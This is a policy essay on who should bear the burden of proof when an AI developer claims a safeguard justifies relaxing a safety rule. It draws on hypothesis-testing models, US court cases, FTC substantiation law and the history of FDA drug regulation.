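Bates, Jordan and colleagues show in *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (2022) how to set a standard that deters weak candidates. Their example is a company that knows its drug is useless and can pay $10 million for a trial that passes useless drugs 5% of the time. If approval brings $100 million, the company expects to lose $5 million by running the trial, so it stays out. If approval brings $1 billion, it expects to gain $40 million, so it runs the trial. If 20 useless drugs enter trials for every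 effective one, and the trials pass 80% of effective drugs, about 56% of approved drugs would be useless.

Let *p* be the chance that a useless product passes by luck, *R* the profit from approval and *C* the cost of the test. Bluffing has an expected profit of *pR* − *C*, so it doesn't pay as long as *p* is no greater than *C*/*R*. If the test costs $5 million and approval would bring in $1 billion, the limit is 0.5%. At the customary 5%, a developer with a useless safeguard would expect to make $45 million by taking the test.

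The same formula can produce a more lenient standard. If only $25 million is at stake, the limit is 20%. Insisting on 5% would turn away good products unnecessarily, since 20% is enough to deter bluffers. In a case about safeguards, *R* is only what the developer gains from the relaxation, which may be a few million dollars saved on paperwork or the profit from releasing a model months earlier.

The regulator doesn't need a starting probability to apply this limit. Bates and colleagues prove that a regulator who doesn't know how many applicants are bluffing gets the best worst-case outcome by making bluffing unprofitable. If bluffing is profitable and nearly all applicants are bluffers, approvals do more harm than good. Making it unprofitable keeps bluffers away, so the worst outcome is that nobody applies.

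Many AI tests are cheap to run, which makes the limit very strict. If a test costs $50,000 and $1 billion is at stake, the limit is 0.005%, which hardly any test could meet. The regulator could raise the limit by imposing a penalty *F* for failing, which would make it (*C* + *F*)/(*R* + *F*). For the $5 million test, a $50 million penalty would raise the limit from 0.5% to about 5.2%, so the customary standard would be enough. However, a working safeguard also fails sometimes, and a small company may not be able to risk the penalty.

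Regulators could also reward strong results more than weak ones. *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation* (Chugg, Ghosh and Ramdas, 2026) extends the method to evidence that arrives in stages. It uses a running score that, for a useless product, has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20 and at most a 1 in 200 chance of ever reaching 200. Suppose a developer pays $5 million to enter. The regulator could grant a partial relaxation worth $40 million when the score reaches 20 and a further one worth $600 million at 200. A developer bluffing about a useless product would expect at most $2 million from the first and $3 million from the second, which only covers the entry cost, even if it stops when its score is highest.

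All of this deters companies that know their product is useless. Bates and colleagues acknowledge that companies seldom know this for certain, and that the researchers' own calculation leaves out lawsuits, damage to reputation and other checks on bluffing. A developer that wrongly trusts its filter will take the test anyway, so the limit is a minimum standard. *Strategic Hypothesis Testing* (Hossain, Chen and Chen, 2025) models companies that have private beliefs instead of certain knowledge. The regulator in the model chooses a threshold that balances wrongful approvals against wrongful rejections, allowing for how companies will respond.

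### When nobody knows the numbers

One objection is that a regulator will never know these figures. Nobody has measured how often developers announce safeguards that don't work, and estimates of the harm from a misused model can differ by a factor of a thousand. A figure as exact as 54% would therefore imply more certainty than the regulator has.

The agency doesn't need precise figures if every plausible figure leads to the same decision. Suppose developers with failing filters announce them anywhere from 60% to 95% of the time. If the agency was 50% confident that a filter works, the announcement would leave it 50% to 61% confident. If it was 70% confident, its confidence would rise to at most 79%. For an announcement alone to raise the agency's confidence from 50% to 90%, developers with failing filters would have to announce them less than about 11% of the time. That is hard to believe,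 because many developers don't know that their filters fail.

Rough estimates are often enough to answer the deterrence question too. Bates and colleagues assumed $50 million in trial costs and calculated what a company could expect to earn by putting a placebo through three simplified versions of US drug approval.

| Approval requires | Chance a placebo passes | Profit if approved: $1 billion | $10 billion | $100 billion |
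|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success in two trials | 0.0625% | −$49 million | −$44 million | $13 million |
| Success in one trial at a stricter level | 0.5% | −$45 million | $0 | $450 million |
| Success in either of two trials | 4.94% | −$1 million | $444 million | $4.9 billion |

Although profit rises tenfold from one column to the next, only two of the nine results are close enough to zero for a modest error to matter. The choice of range still needs care. Tetenov had earlier concluded that a false approval rate of up to 15% would deter bluffing for an average drug. Bates and colleagues reached a stricter conclusion because they considered unusually cheap trials and unusually profitable drugs, which a bluffer would choose.

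Ranges work less well for catastrophic harm. If the harm is 1,000 times the cost of the rule, the agency needs to be 99.9% sure the filter works. With the example's figures, four passed tests would be enough, but only if the tests were fully independent. If one failing filter in 50 has a flaw that every tester would miss, the agency can't reach even 99%, however many tests the filter passes. Repeating the same kind of test is then a waste of money, and the agency should look for a different kind of evidence or keep the rule.

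## Who has to prove what, and how strongly

An agency sometimes has to decide whether to keep or relax a rule without enough evidence to be confident either way. The burden of proof determines which side loses in that situation. Lawyers divide it into the burden of production, which is the duty to supply evidence, and the burden of persuasion, which is the risk of losing if the matter stays unclear. The standard of proof is how strong the evidence has to be.

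American civil cases usually require a "preponderance of the evidence", which means more likely than not. Criminal courts require proof beyond reasonable doubt. Courts don't attach a percentage to "beyond reasonable doubt", but percentages make it easier to see how the parts interact. The possible outcomes below for the invented agency and its filter use the same figures as before.

| Evidence | Chance the filter works | Who has to persuade | How sure the agency must be | Result |
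|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | Developer, that it works | More than 50% | Rule stays |
| None | 50% | Agency, that it fails | More than 50% | Rule relaxed |
| One test passed | 88% | Developer, that it works | More than 50% | Rule relaxed |
| One test passed | 88% | Developer, that it works | More than 90% | Rule stays |
| One test failed | 12% | Agency, that it fails | More than 90% | Rule relaxed |

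The result depends entirely on who has to persuade when there is no evidence, and on the standard of proof when the filter has passed one test. In the last row, the filter has failed its only test, but the developer still gets its relaxation because the agency is only 88% sure the filter doesn't work.

The burden of production, which is the duty to produce evidence, matters most when a developer offers only its announcement. In the example, the announcement left the agency 54% sure that the filter works, which is enough under the ordinary civil standard. A developer with the burden of production would still lose, because it brought no evidence beyond its own word.

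Officials sometimes assign these burdens without noticing. If a company may release a model as long as outside evaluators find nothing wrong, the evaluators carry both burdens, and the release goes ahead if they run out of time before finding a problem.

### The case for putting the burden on developers

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a US Commerce Department agency, argues in *Proof of Claims and Trustworthiness* (2024) that companies releasing AI systems should have to prove that the systems perform as claimed, and keep proving it throughout each system's life. Four arguments support this, and each has a serious objection.

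The developer holds most of the information about its model, but that information isn't proof that the model is safe. However many attacks a filter stops, somebody may still find one that works. In an online debate among people concerned with AI safety, one participant therefore suggested replacing "burden of proof" with "burden of evidence". A developer might show, for example, that it had spent a stated amount on having people try to break the safeguard and that they had found no problems. This is a sensible correction, since companies can supply such evidence. However, it settles only the burden of production, meaning who must supply evidence. A regulator would still have to say how much evidence is enough and what happens if the results are mixed.

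A developer can also test more cheaply than anyone else, because it doesn't have to negotiate access to its own system. But a test costs much the same whatever the size of the company, so the $3 million test in the earlier example would hardly matter to a leading developer but could put a start-up out of business. NTIA cites a warning that mandatory licences would create a "regulatory moat" around established firms, and it accepts that regulators have to weigh requiring proof in advance against keeping the market easy to enter. It also considers mandatory certification of all AI systems impractical. A rule limited to the most capable models would avoid much of this problem. Where it doesn't, helping small firms pay for tests seems better than taking their word, because a weak safeguard on an equally capable model is just as dangerous at a small company.

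The developer profits when a requirement is relaxed, so it seems fair that it should pay to justify the change. But customers and patients may benefit too, and delay can lead to deaths. Critics of the US drug regulator complain that it took longer than Britain's to approve a Covid vaccine, though it has also been criticized for approving an Alzheimer's drug too readily. The harm from delay is a good reason to set a less demanding standard of proof, but a weaker reason to excuse the developer from producing evidence, since it can also produce evidence of that harm.

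Finally, some of the harm would be irreversible, so doubt should count against relaxing the rule. But a strict standard could become a ban. In the same debate, the original proposal asked developers to show beyond reasonable doubt that their models are safe. A critic replied that nobody knows what such a proof would look like, so the most obvious interpretation was that all AI development would have to stop. Another participant worried that strict rules might hold back a responsible developer and let a less responsible one get ahead.

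The critic's objection is strong when a company needs permission to release a model at all, but weaker when the company wants relief from a rule it can comply with. In the second case, a developer that fails to prove its filter works can still sell its model if the model goes through the outside tests. The objection is strong again if the rule is impossible to satisfy, or if complying takes so long that it effectively keeps the company off the market.

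### Dropping a safety rule: *State Farm*

The U.S. Supreme Court dealt with a related problem in car safety in *Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n v. State Farm* (1983). The case concerned a 1977 rule that required "passive restraints", which protect people in a crash without any action on their part. Carmakers could choose between airbags and automatic seatbelts. The federal road safety agency, NHTSA, estimated that passive restraints could prevent about 12,000 deaths a year and expected airbags in 60% of new cars.

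But by 1981, the manufacturers planned to use automatic belts in about 99% of new cars, and owners could permanently detach most of those belts. NHTSA concluded that the rule might achieve very little for its cost of about $1 billion. It revoked the rule, and insurers sued.

The manufacturers' association argued that courts should review the revocation as leniently as they review an agency's refusal to make a rule. The Court disagreed, partly because the statute treated orders "revoking" and "establishing" safety standards alike. It also reasoned that an agency that adopts a rule has made an informed judgment that the rule serves the purposes Congress set, so the agency has to give a reasoned explanation if it later reverses itself. The Court accepted that circumstances change, but saw no reason to presume that they call for less regulation rather than different or stricter regulation.

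All nine justices agreed that NHTSA had not adequately explained its decision on airbags. If drivers were going to detach the belts, the logical response was to stop accepting detachable belts and require airbags, which NHTSA still considered effective. The agency had not discussed that option.

Five of the nine justices also found that NHTSA had dismissed the detachable belts too quickly. In surveys of Volkswagen Rabbits, 84% of people with automatic belts used them, compared with 34% of those with manual belts. NHTSA doubted that this would hold for all cars, because the Rabbits had a device that discouraged people from detaching the belt and Rabbit buyers were not typical. The Court left that judgment to the agency. But NHTSA had not considered that an automatic belt, once reattached, keeps working until someone detaches it again, so forgetful drivers might well stay protected. The other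 four thought the agency's explanation on this point was adequate. They added that a new administration may reasonably weigh costs and benefits differently from the last one.

The Court said that an agency may revoke a rule because of serious doubts about its benefits, even without certainty, but it has to explain the evidence it has and, generally, why it is acting before looking for more. The Court also said that NHTSA could have suspended or delayed the rule while it studied an airbag requirement.

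The case also bears on company assurances. The first automatic belts that NHTSA approved could not be detached. In 1974 it accepted a carmaker's suggestion to use an ordinary latch, provided that the car had a buzzer and an ignition interlock, which stops the car from starting, to encourage people to refasten the belt. Congress banned those devices later that year. NHTSA then dropped the condition but kept accepting the detachable belt, even though the safeguard that had justified it was gone.

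An agency that had already adopted the outside testing rule could not justify revoking it just by pointing to a company's filter. The agency would have to explain why the filter made the tests unnecessary, and it would be wise to explain why a narrower change, such as dropping only the tests that duplicate what the filter covers, would not be enough. An agency that has only proposed a rule has less to explain if it abandons the proposal. A company therefore has good reason to announce its filter before the agency adopts the final rule.

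After the ruling, the transportation secretary adopted a new passive-restraint rule. According to a later Department of Justice brief, it was phased in starting in September 1986.

### Delaying a standard: *International Harvester*

In *International Harvester Co. v. Ruckelshaus* (1973), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, reviewed the Environmental Protection Agency's (EPA) 1972 refusal to grant carmakers a delay in meeting emissions standards. Congress had required 1975 models to emit 90% less hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide than the 1970 limits allowed. The EPA could suspend the standards for one year if, among other conditions, a manufacturer "established" that the necessary technology was not available.

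The agency had data on about 500 test vehicles. Only one had met the 1975 limits, and none had been driven the 50,000 miles over which cars would have to meet them. The EPA nonetheless predicted that the manufacturers could comply. It based this prediction on their data, which it adjusted for factors such as the lead content of future petrol, the ageing of the pollution controls and the replacement of a key part.

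The court divided the burden between the carmakers and the EPA. The carmakers controlled the data, so they had to produce results showing that they could not comply, and they had done so. Once the EPA relied on a prediction to overcome those results, it had to show that its method was reliable, because the method was its own.

The judges found serious weaknesses in the method. For Ford, the EPA had assumed that emissions would fall as the car aged, so it multiplied the early readings by about 0.8. The National Academy of Sciences, which Congress had asked to study the question, had used a factor of 2.5. For General Motors, the EPA had taken emissions data from cars without catalytic converters and estimated what the emissions would be with a converter tested mainly on Fords. The forecast for the three largest companies was based on one Ford, one Chrysler and one hypothetical General Motors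 car.

The court then set the standard of proof by comparing the two possible errors. If the EPA wrongly refused a delay, the consequences could spread through an industry that supported about one in seven American jobs. The Academy expected a wrongly granted delay to have only a small effect on total emissions, because 1974 cars would already be much cleaner than uncontrolled ones. The court thought the EPA had come close to requiring proof beyond reasonable doubt, and held that a preponderance of the evidence was enough.

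An EPA official had argued that wrongly refusing the delay was the less serious error, because the agency could relax the standards later if the technology failed to arrive, but probably couldn't tighten them again after wrongly granting a delay. The court replied that relaxing the standards late would also do harm. Ford seemed to be ahead on emission control, and cleaner cars performed worse. If the EPA relaxed the standards at the last minute because General Motors couldn't meet them, Ford would have spent money making its cars less attractive. Regulators who plan to keep a strict AI rule and relax it if necessary face the same problem, since the developer that prepared most thoroughly may lose the most.

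The court sent the case back to the EPA instead of ordering a delay itself, because the agency had not yet decided whether the companies had acted in good faith or whether a delay was essential to the public interest. It also invited the agency to consider interim limits, which the EPA adopted when it granted the delay in April 1973. Chief Judge Bazelon agreed with the result but doubted that judges could assess engineering assumptions. He wanted the agency to let opposing experts challenge its methods before it decided.

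### What the cases leave open

Neither court decided how much weight to give an unverified promise. In *State Farm* nobody disputed what the manufacturers planned to do, and in *International Harvester* the companies had supplied test results. But under the reasoning in *International Harvester*, whoever makes a prediction has to show that it is reliable. This suggests that a developer that predicts from its own tests that a filter will stop real attackers should have to defend that prediction.

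The court's choice of a moderate standard is harder to apply to AI, because it depended on a one-year delay that would do modest environmental harm. If the harm could be both enormous and irreversible, the same comparison of errors would favour a stricter standard.

Later decisions have adjusted both cases without overturning them. In *FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2009), the Supreme Court held that an agency changing its policy needn't show that the new one is better than the old, but must explain the change more fully if it rests on facts that contradict the agency's earlier findings or if people have relied on the old policy. In 1981, the D.C. Circuit gave the EPA more freedom to predict technical progress when manufacturers have more time to prepare. In *Loper Bright* (2024), the Supreme Court ended judicial deference to agencies' reasonable readings of unclear statutes, but agencies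 still have to explain their decisions.

Enforcement leaves a larger gap. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), the Supreme Court held that courts generally can't review an agency's decision not to enforce a law in a particular case. So an agency that would have to justify revoking a testing rule may be able to stop pursuing violations of it with little explanation. Legislators have even more freedom, because *State Farm* doesn't apply to them and Congress can repeal a statute without producing any evidence.

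The history of the emission limits also shows that one delay can be followed by others. The D.C. Circuit said that its view of a one-year suspension did not support further ones, but regulators and Congress postponed the limits again. The full hydrocarbon standard applied only from the 1980 models, and the carbon monoxide standard from 1981.

### Evidence before the claim

A separate body of US law already requires companies to have evidence for many of their claims. Under the substantiation doctrine, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which acts against unfair and deceptive business practices, expects a company to have a reasonable basis for a factual claim about its product before making the claim. A company that finds good evidence only after the FTC asks has still broken the rule, even if the claim is true.

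The doctrine goes back to the commission's 1972 decision in *Pfizer*, which concerned advertisements claiming that a sunburn treatment called Un-Burn anaesthetised nerves in the skin. The commission dismissed the complaint but kept the principle. What counts as a reasonable basis depends on what are now called the Pfizer factors. The table applies them to an invented claim, "Our filter blocks 99% of requests for help with biological weapons."

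| Pfizer factor | Applied to the filter |
|---|---|
| Type of claim | It is specific and numerical, and customers can't safely check it, so the company needs strong evidence. |
| Type of product | The model is widely available and some of its abilities are dangerous, which also calls for strong evidence. |
| Consequences if the claim is false | Customers may deploy a dangerous model with too few precautions, and an attack could kill people. |
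| Benefits if the claim is true | Customers can choose a safer product, so the standard shouldn't be so high that it silences accurate claims. |
| Cost of getting the evidence | Running test prompts is cheap. Specialist biologists cost more, but not much compared with developing the model. |
| What experts consider reasonable | They would probably expect skilled attackers, repeated attempts, unfamiliar prompts and a published failure rate. |

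Most of the factors favour a demanding standard. Suppose the company tried 200 prompts and two got through. It could accurately report that the filter blocked 99% of them, but with so small a sample the true rate could be as low as about 96%. If the company also wrote the prompts itself, its evidence would support a claim about those prompts but not about requests in general.

The FTC has applied the doctrine to AI. In 2025 it took action against Workado, which advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. The commission alleged that independent testing had found the tool only 53% accurate on general-purpose content. Workado agreed to an order that bars it from making claims about the tool's effectiveness without reliable evidence.

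A regulator considering whether to relax a rule can use the doctrine to justify asking for evidence. A company that has advertised a safeguard should already have that evidence on file, so providing it takes little extra work, and a refusal is informative. But the doctrine requires only a reasonable basis for a claim, which is less than proof that a safeguard can replace a rule. It also mainly concerns statements to customers, and may not cover a claim that a company makes only in a letter to legislators.

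The FTC has subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in an investigation of possible consumer protection violations that began in the summer. CBS News's *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) reported that the commission confirmed the subpoenas in mid-October. It reportedly asked for documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Axios's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026) reported that the commission later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands. Anthropic said the investigation could bring significant costs and changes to the design of its models. A subpoena requires a company to produce evidence, which regulators usually lack when they read an announcement, but it doesn't establish that the company has done anything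 wrong.

### The Senate's duty-of-care proposal

The Senate proposal of September 2026 would create a similar power specifically for AI by letting the commerce secretary request proof that companies had taken reasonable steps. Rozen (2026), in *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe*, reported that the obligation to take these steps is known as a duty of care, and that the secretary could also send government auditors to test the products. Rozen's earlier article, *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* (2026), adds that the duty would cover "catastrophic risks" from the most advanced models. The government could block the release of models it considered unsafe, and companies could challenge the decision in federal court.

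The proposal clearly puts a burden of production on developers once the secretary asks. The standard is much less clear, because Rozen could not establish what would count as "reasonable". It is also unclear from the reports who would have to persuade the court in a dispute over a blocked model. This could matter more than the rest, because the evidence about a developer's safeguards may be inconclusive. The developer could then win if the government had to prove the danger, but the model would stay off the market if the developer had to prove that its precautions were reasonable.

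The negotiators also planned to stop states from enforcing their own laws on certain AI risks. The bill would therefore have imposed a new federal duty on developers in states with such laws while relaxing their existing obligations. Because the federal duty was undefined, it might have been weaker than the state laws it displaced.

The proposal's prospects were poor from the start. President Trump said on 14 September that existing powers were adequate, which suggested that he would not sign it. Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, wanted national laboratories to test the most powerful models, and Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* describes her separate framework for catastrophic risks. Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the talks had stalled by 29 September. Ted Cruz,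 the committee's Republican chair, told them that there was still no bipartisan agreement on the bill and that the committee could take it up only after the November election, in the last weeks of the outgoing Congress.

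## Proof of effect in drug regulation

The Senate negotiators never settled what would count as "reasonable" steps. American drug law had a similar gap until 1962. Companies had to show that a new drug was safe, but for most drugs they didn't have to show that it worked. That year, Congress began to require "substantial evidence" of benefit from controlled trials, which compare patients who receive a drug with similar patients who do not.

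### The 1962 amendments

In 1937, an untested medicine called Elixir Sulfanilamide killed more than 100 Americans. In response, Congress passed a law in 1938 requiring companies to give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) evidence that a new drug was safe before selling it. According to the FDA's *Celebrating 50 Years of Drug Regulations*, the agency sometimes also demanded proof of benefit for drugs meant to treat deadly diseases that doctors could already treat. It reasoned that a useless drug is unsafe when it takes the place of a working one. The same reasoning applies when an AI developer replaces a working rule with a filter that has no effect.

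For most drugs, however, the FDA had no mandate to ask for proof of effect. It also had to act quickly, because an application took effect after 60 days unless the agency intervened.

The push for change began with Senate hearings in 1959, which at first concerned drug prices. Thalidomide, a sedative that doctors abroad also gave to pregnant women for morning sickness, then added to the pressure. Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, refused to approve it because the American company had supplied too little evidence. By late 1961, foreign health officials had linked the drug to severe birth defects, which eventually affected thousands of children. The company had meanwhile distributed it to nearly 20,000 patients without the FDA's knowledge, and the agency identified 17 cases of the defects in the United States.

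Thalidomide was a failure of safety, but the amendments that Congress passed in October 1962 also required companies to prove a drug's benefit through "adequate and well controlled" studies by qualified experts. The amendments also ended the automatic approval of drugs when the agency didn't act in time.

The amount of evidence that counts as substantial has varied. Kaplan (2026), in *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals*, found that since 2017 the most common number of studies supporting a new drug's approval has been one. In 2024, more than two-thirds of new drugs were approved on the basis of a single study, according to KFF Health News' *Many New Drugs Were Approved After Just One Study, Analysis Finds* (2026). A single large trial can be convincing, but it leaves the result unreplicated.

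### The review of older drugs

The amendments also covered drugs that the FDA had already approved on safety alone. About 4,000 of these were still on the market. In 1966 the agency hired the National Academy of Sciences to review the companies' evidence. Over three years, 30 panels of six experts assessed about 3,400 products with 16,000 approved uses.

The panels found 12% of the products effective for everything their makers claimed. They rated 40% of the uses as less than effective, a category that included uses with thin or mixed evidence. The FDA then analysed further data and had new trials designed where needed. By 1984 it had finished 98% of the work and concluded that about a third of the new drugs approved between 1938 and 1962 were ineffective.

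Many of the companies probably believed their claims, and doctors had prescribed the drugs for years. But patients often recover without treatment, so a useless drug can appear to work. A useless filter against rare attacks can also appear to work, because most years pass without an attack. Regulators can't apply the one-third figure to AI safeguards, which are a different kind of product.

The review also showed how hard it is to demand proof once drugs are already on the market. It took the FDA nearly two decades, partly because companies contested its findings in hearings and in court. Requiring proof before drugs were sold had drawbacks too. For two decades, critics argued that the law and the FDA's oversight gave Americans slower access to new medicines than people had in other countries. That debate faded after 1992, when companies began paying fees to support faster reviews.

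### Selective reporting

Companies must register with the FDA every trial they intend to use to support an application. They state in advance how they will collect and analyse the data, and later hand over the raw data so that FDA statisticians can check the results. In *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008) compared the FDA's files on 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, with 12,564 patients, to what medical journals published about them.

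| FDA's judgment of the trial | Trials | Published as positive | Published as not positive | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Questionable | 12 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Negative | 24 | 5 | 3 | 16 |

A doctor who read every published trial would have seen 48 positive results out of 51, or 94%. The FDA's files showed 38 positive results out of 74, or 51%. Eleven journal articles presented a trial as positive although it had failed on the main outcome specified in its protocol. Nine of those articles omitted that outcome.

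The drugs outperformed placebos, inert treatments given for comparison, but their average advantage looked about a third larger in the journals than in the full data. Turner and colleagues could not tell whether the companies, the researchers or the journals were responsible for the difference.

Journals in 2005 and Congress in 2007 tightened the rules on registering and reporting trials. *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022) later examined 30 trials of four newer antidepressants. Journals had accurately reported all 15 positive trials and seven of the 15 that were not positive. That was a clear improvement, but the other eight results were still missing or misleading.

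A developer that publishes three successful tests of its filter may have run only those three or thirty in all. The regulator therefore needs to know about every test, and the developer should register each one before it has the results. Registration is harder to enforce for AI than for drugs. A drug trial involves hundreds of patients and their doctors, so a company can hardly conceal it, whereas an AI developer can run an automated test overnight and delete the results. To check that the developer registered every test, the regulator would need computer logs, or test questions that the developer can't run on its own.

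Developers can fairly object that their engineers run thousands of small tests in ordinary work and that registering all of them would be absurd. A regulator could require registration only for tests that a developer wants to use to support a request for a relaxation of the rules, and could also require the developer to disclose any other test of the same claim on the same version of the safeguard.

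### Surrogate endpoints

Honest and complete results can still mislead if the tests measured the wrong thing. A surrogate endpoint is a measurement that stands in for the outcome that matters, such as tumour size instead of survival. Researchers use surrogates to get answers sooner and with fewer patients, but a treatment may improve the surrogate without helping anyone.

The best-known example concerns drugs that suppress extra heartbeats. Heart attack survivors who have many extra heartbeats are more likely to die suddenly, so suppressing those beats seemed reasonable. *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity* recounts that the FDA approved one such drug, flecainide, in 1985 for a more serious rhythm disorder. Two years later, researchers began the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial to find out whether suppressing the extra beats saved lives.

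The trial enrolled only people whose extra beats the drugs could suppress, so by the surrogate measure the drugs worked for every participant. The researchers then randomly gave each person the drug or a placebo. Journal Watch's *Final Report CAST Study* (1991) reports that after an average of ten months, 63 of 755 patients on flecainide or a similar drug, encainide, had died, compared with 26 of 743 on placebo. This is roughly one extra death for every 21 people treated. Many of the extra deaths came from disturbed heart rhythms, the problem the drugs were supposed to prevent. The researchers had stopped both drugs early, in 1989, and could not explain why the drugs killed people.

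A chatbot's refusal rate on a fixed set of questions is also a surrogate. The regulator cares about how much harm people do with the chatbot's help, which can diverge from the refusal rate even if the model behaves the same way in tests as in use. Suppose that out of 1,000 dangerous requests, 900 come from curious people who would never act on the answer and 100 from people who would. A filter that blocks all of the first group's requests and 20 of the second's has a refusal rate of 92% but reduces harm by only about 20%.

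A safeguard could even increase harm, as the heart drugs did. Security staff ask many of the same questions as criminals because both are looking for flaws in software. If a filter blocks staff, who ask openly, but misses criminals, who disguise their requests, more flaws may stay open to attack even though the refusal rate looks excellent. This is only a possibility, but the refusal rate alone could not rule it out.

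### Accelerated approval

Since 1992, the FDA has been able to grant accelerated approval, based on a surrogate endpoint alone, to drugs for serious diseases that lack good treatments. The company must show an effect that is "reasonably likely" to predict a real benefit. Policy & Medicine's *HHS OIG Reviews FDA's Accelerated Approval of Aducanumab* (2025) points out that neither the FDA nor federal law defines that phrase. The company must then run a confirmatory trial to find out whether patients live longer or feel better. If the trial fails, the FDA can withdraw the approval.

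Accelerated approval allows a drug to be sold before its benefit is fully proven, and its weak point has been the follow-up. *Delays in Confirmatory Trials for Drug Applications Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval*, a report by the US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG), covers 278 accelerated approvals granted by the end of 2021. Of these, 104 still had incomplete confirmatory trials, and 35 of those had at least one trial past its original deadline. Four were between five and nearly twelve years late. Public insurance programmes spent more than $18 billion over four years on the drugs with late trials.

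Even when confirmatory trials finish, they often fail to show that a drug helps patients. In *Clinical benefit and regulatory outcomes of cancer drugs receiving accelerated approval*, Liu and colleagues (2024) followed 46 approvals from 2013 to 2017 for more than five years. In 19 cases the drug had not improved survival or quality of life, and in seven there were no results yet. The FDA also based 29 of 48 conversions to regular approval on surrogates again, so a drug with regular approval may still not have been shown to help patients live longer.

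More recent figures are mixed. *Comparison of the conditional approvals for anticancer drugs supported by single-arm trials* counted 67 cancer drugs in the United States still awaiting confirmation, 18 of which had missed their deadline. In September 2026 the FDA withdrew one approved use of the lung cancer drug Zepzelca after a trial failed to show longer survival, as Attobrah (2026) reported in *FDA Withdraws Zepzelca Approval for Previously Treated Small Cell Lung Cancer*. Another use of the drug remains approved.

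The FDA also orders follow-up studies of drugs outside this programme. Eglovitch (2026) reported in *FDA finds most postmarketing requirements, commitments progressing on schedule* that most companies met these obligations in the 2024 fiscal year. One serious exception is Tavneos, a drug for rare autoimmune diseases, which the FDA approved in 2021 against the advice of some of its own experts. The FDA required a safety study of 300 patients, but Hilzenrath (2026) found in *The Drugs and Devices Have Been on the Market for Years* that the study had enrolled only 21 by the autumn of 2025. The FDA had meanwhile identified dozens of cases of liver damage with a possible or probable link to the drug.

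### Aduhelm and the 2022 reforms

In June 2021, the FDA granted accelerated approval to Aduhelm, an Alzheimer's drug from Biogen. The drug reduced amyloid plaques, which are protein deposits in the brain, but scientists disagreed about whether this slowed the disease. The agency's outside advisers had voted against approval (RAPS, *OIG raises concerns about accelerated approval*). FDA records showed 13 meetings with Biogen, but congressional investigators found at least 40 (Becker's Hospital Review, *Watchdog flags flaws in FDA's fast-track drug approvals*). Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, offered only limited coverage. Biogen took the drug off the market in January 2024 (AJMC, 2025).

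HHS OIG's *How FDA Used Its Accelerated Approval Pathway Raised Concerns* (2025) reviewed 24 accelerated approvals, including Aduhelm's, and identified problems with three. The FDA had granted all three despite concerns from its own reviewers or advisers. In two of them, the agency had considered analyses outside the company's original plan, and registering a plan gives little protection if the regulator later accepts a different one.

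Such problems are probably less common than three in 24, because the inspectors picked ten of the drugs after people raised concerns about them. Fierce Pharma's *Government watchdog recommends tweaks to FDA accelerated approval program* accordingly described Aduhelm as generally an outlier.

Congress gave the FDA more power over drug companies in December 2022, after years of criticism (Lupkin, 2023). The agency can now require a company to have its confirmatory trial under way before approval, and the company must report on the trial's progress every six months. An FDA spokesperson told the Associated Press that the changes also let the agency withdraw approvals more quickly (Medical Xpress, 2024).

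Starting the trial early may matter most. Once a drug is on sale, the company has less reason to finish the trial quickly, and patients have less reason to join one in which they might receive a placebo. A developer whose rules have already been relaxed would similarly have less reason to finish testing its filter.

### Patients who gained from early access

The best argument for accelerated approval is that some patients would have died waiting for full proof. The leukaemia drug imatinib greatly improved survival, and patients who got it early benefited.

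Naci, Shahzad and colleagues (2025), in *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs*, estimated that about 179,000 Medicare patients received cancer drugs early through 90 accelerated approvals between 2012 and 2020, and that this added 76,164 years of life, an average of about five months per patient. Three of the 90 approvals produced 68% of the gain, and more than half of the patients received drugs for uses with no demonstrated survival benefit. The extra cost to Medicare was $20.1 billion, or about $263,000 per year of life gained.

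Those numbers can support either side. A stricter regulator would have spared many patients an expensive drug that did not prolong their lives, but it might also have delayed the three that saved the most. Nobody knew for certain beforehand which those would be. *Real-World Clinical Oncology Outcomes Associated with the Accelerated Approval Pathway* (To, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) found that patients on most of the drugs studied did better than patients on existing treatments. Some of the researchers work for Genentech, which sells cancer drugs.

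The argument carries over to AI when a rule holds back something people urgently need. It is weaker when relaxing the rule mainly saves the developer money. A cancer patient who takes an unproven drug accepts the risk in the hope of a personal benefit. The victims of a misused model may never have used it, so a regulator has less reason to accept the risk on their behalf.

### A drug-style test of a filter

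The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton has called for an AI approval system modelled on the FDA's (Shibu, 2026, *He Helped Create Modern AI*). A test of whether one safeguard can replace one rule could be much smaller. In the invented case, the company says its filter blocks requests for hacking help. The agency could test that claim with volunteers who try to break into computers set up for the purpose.

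| Element | In a test of the filter |
|---|---|
| Stated outcome | The share of volunteers who take control of a test computer within eight hours |
| Advance registration | The developer files the filter version, number of volunteers, method of analysis and pass mark before the test starts |
| Comparison | Chance decides who gets the model with the filter, the model without it, or no model |
| Independent analysis | Outside statisticians receive the raw logs and calculate the result |
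| Full reporting | The developer discloses every run, including pilots and tests that it stopped early |

Suppose each group has 200 volunteers, and 20% succeed without a model, 60% with the unfiltered model and 30% with the filtered one. The unfiltered model added 40 percentage points to the success rate, and the filter removed 30 of them. The agency could conclude that the filter prevents about three-quarters of the danger the model adds in this setting, even though the same filter might score 97% on a fixed list of questions.

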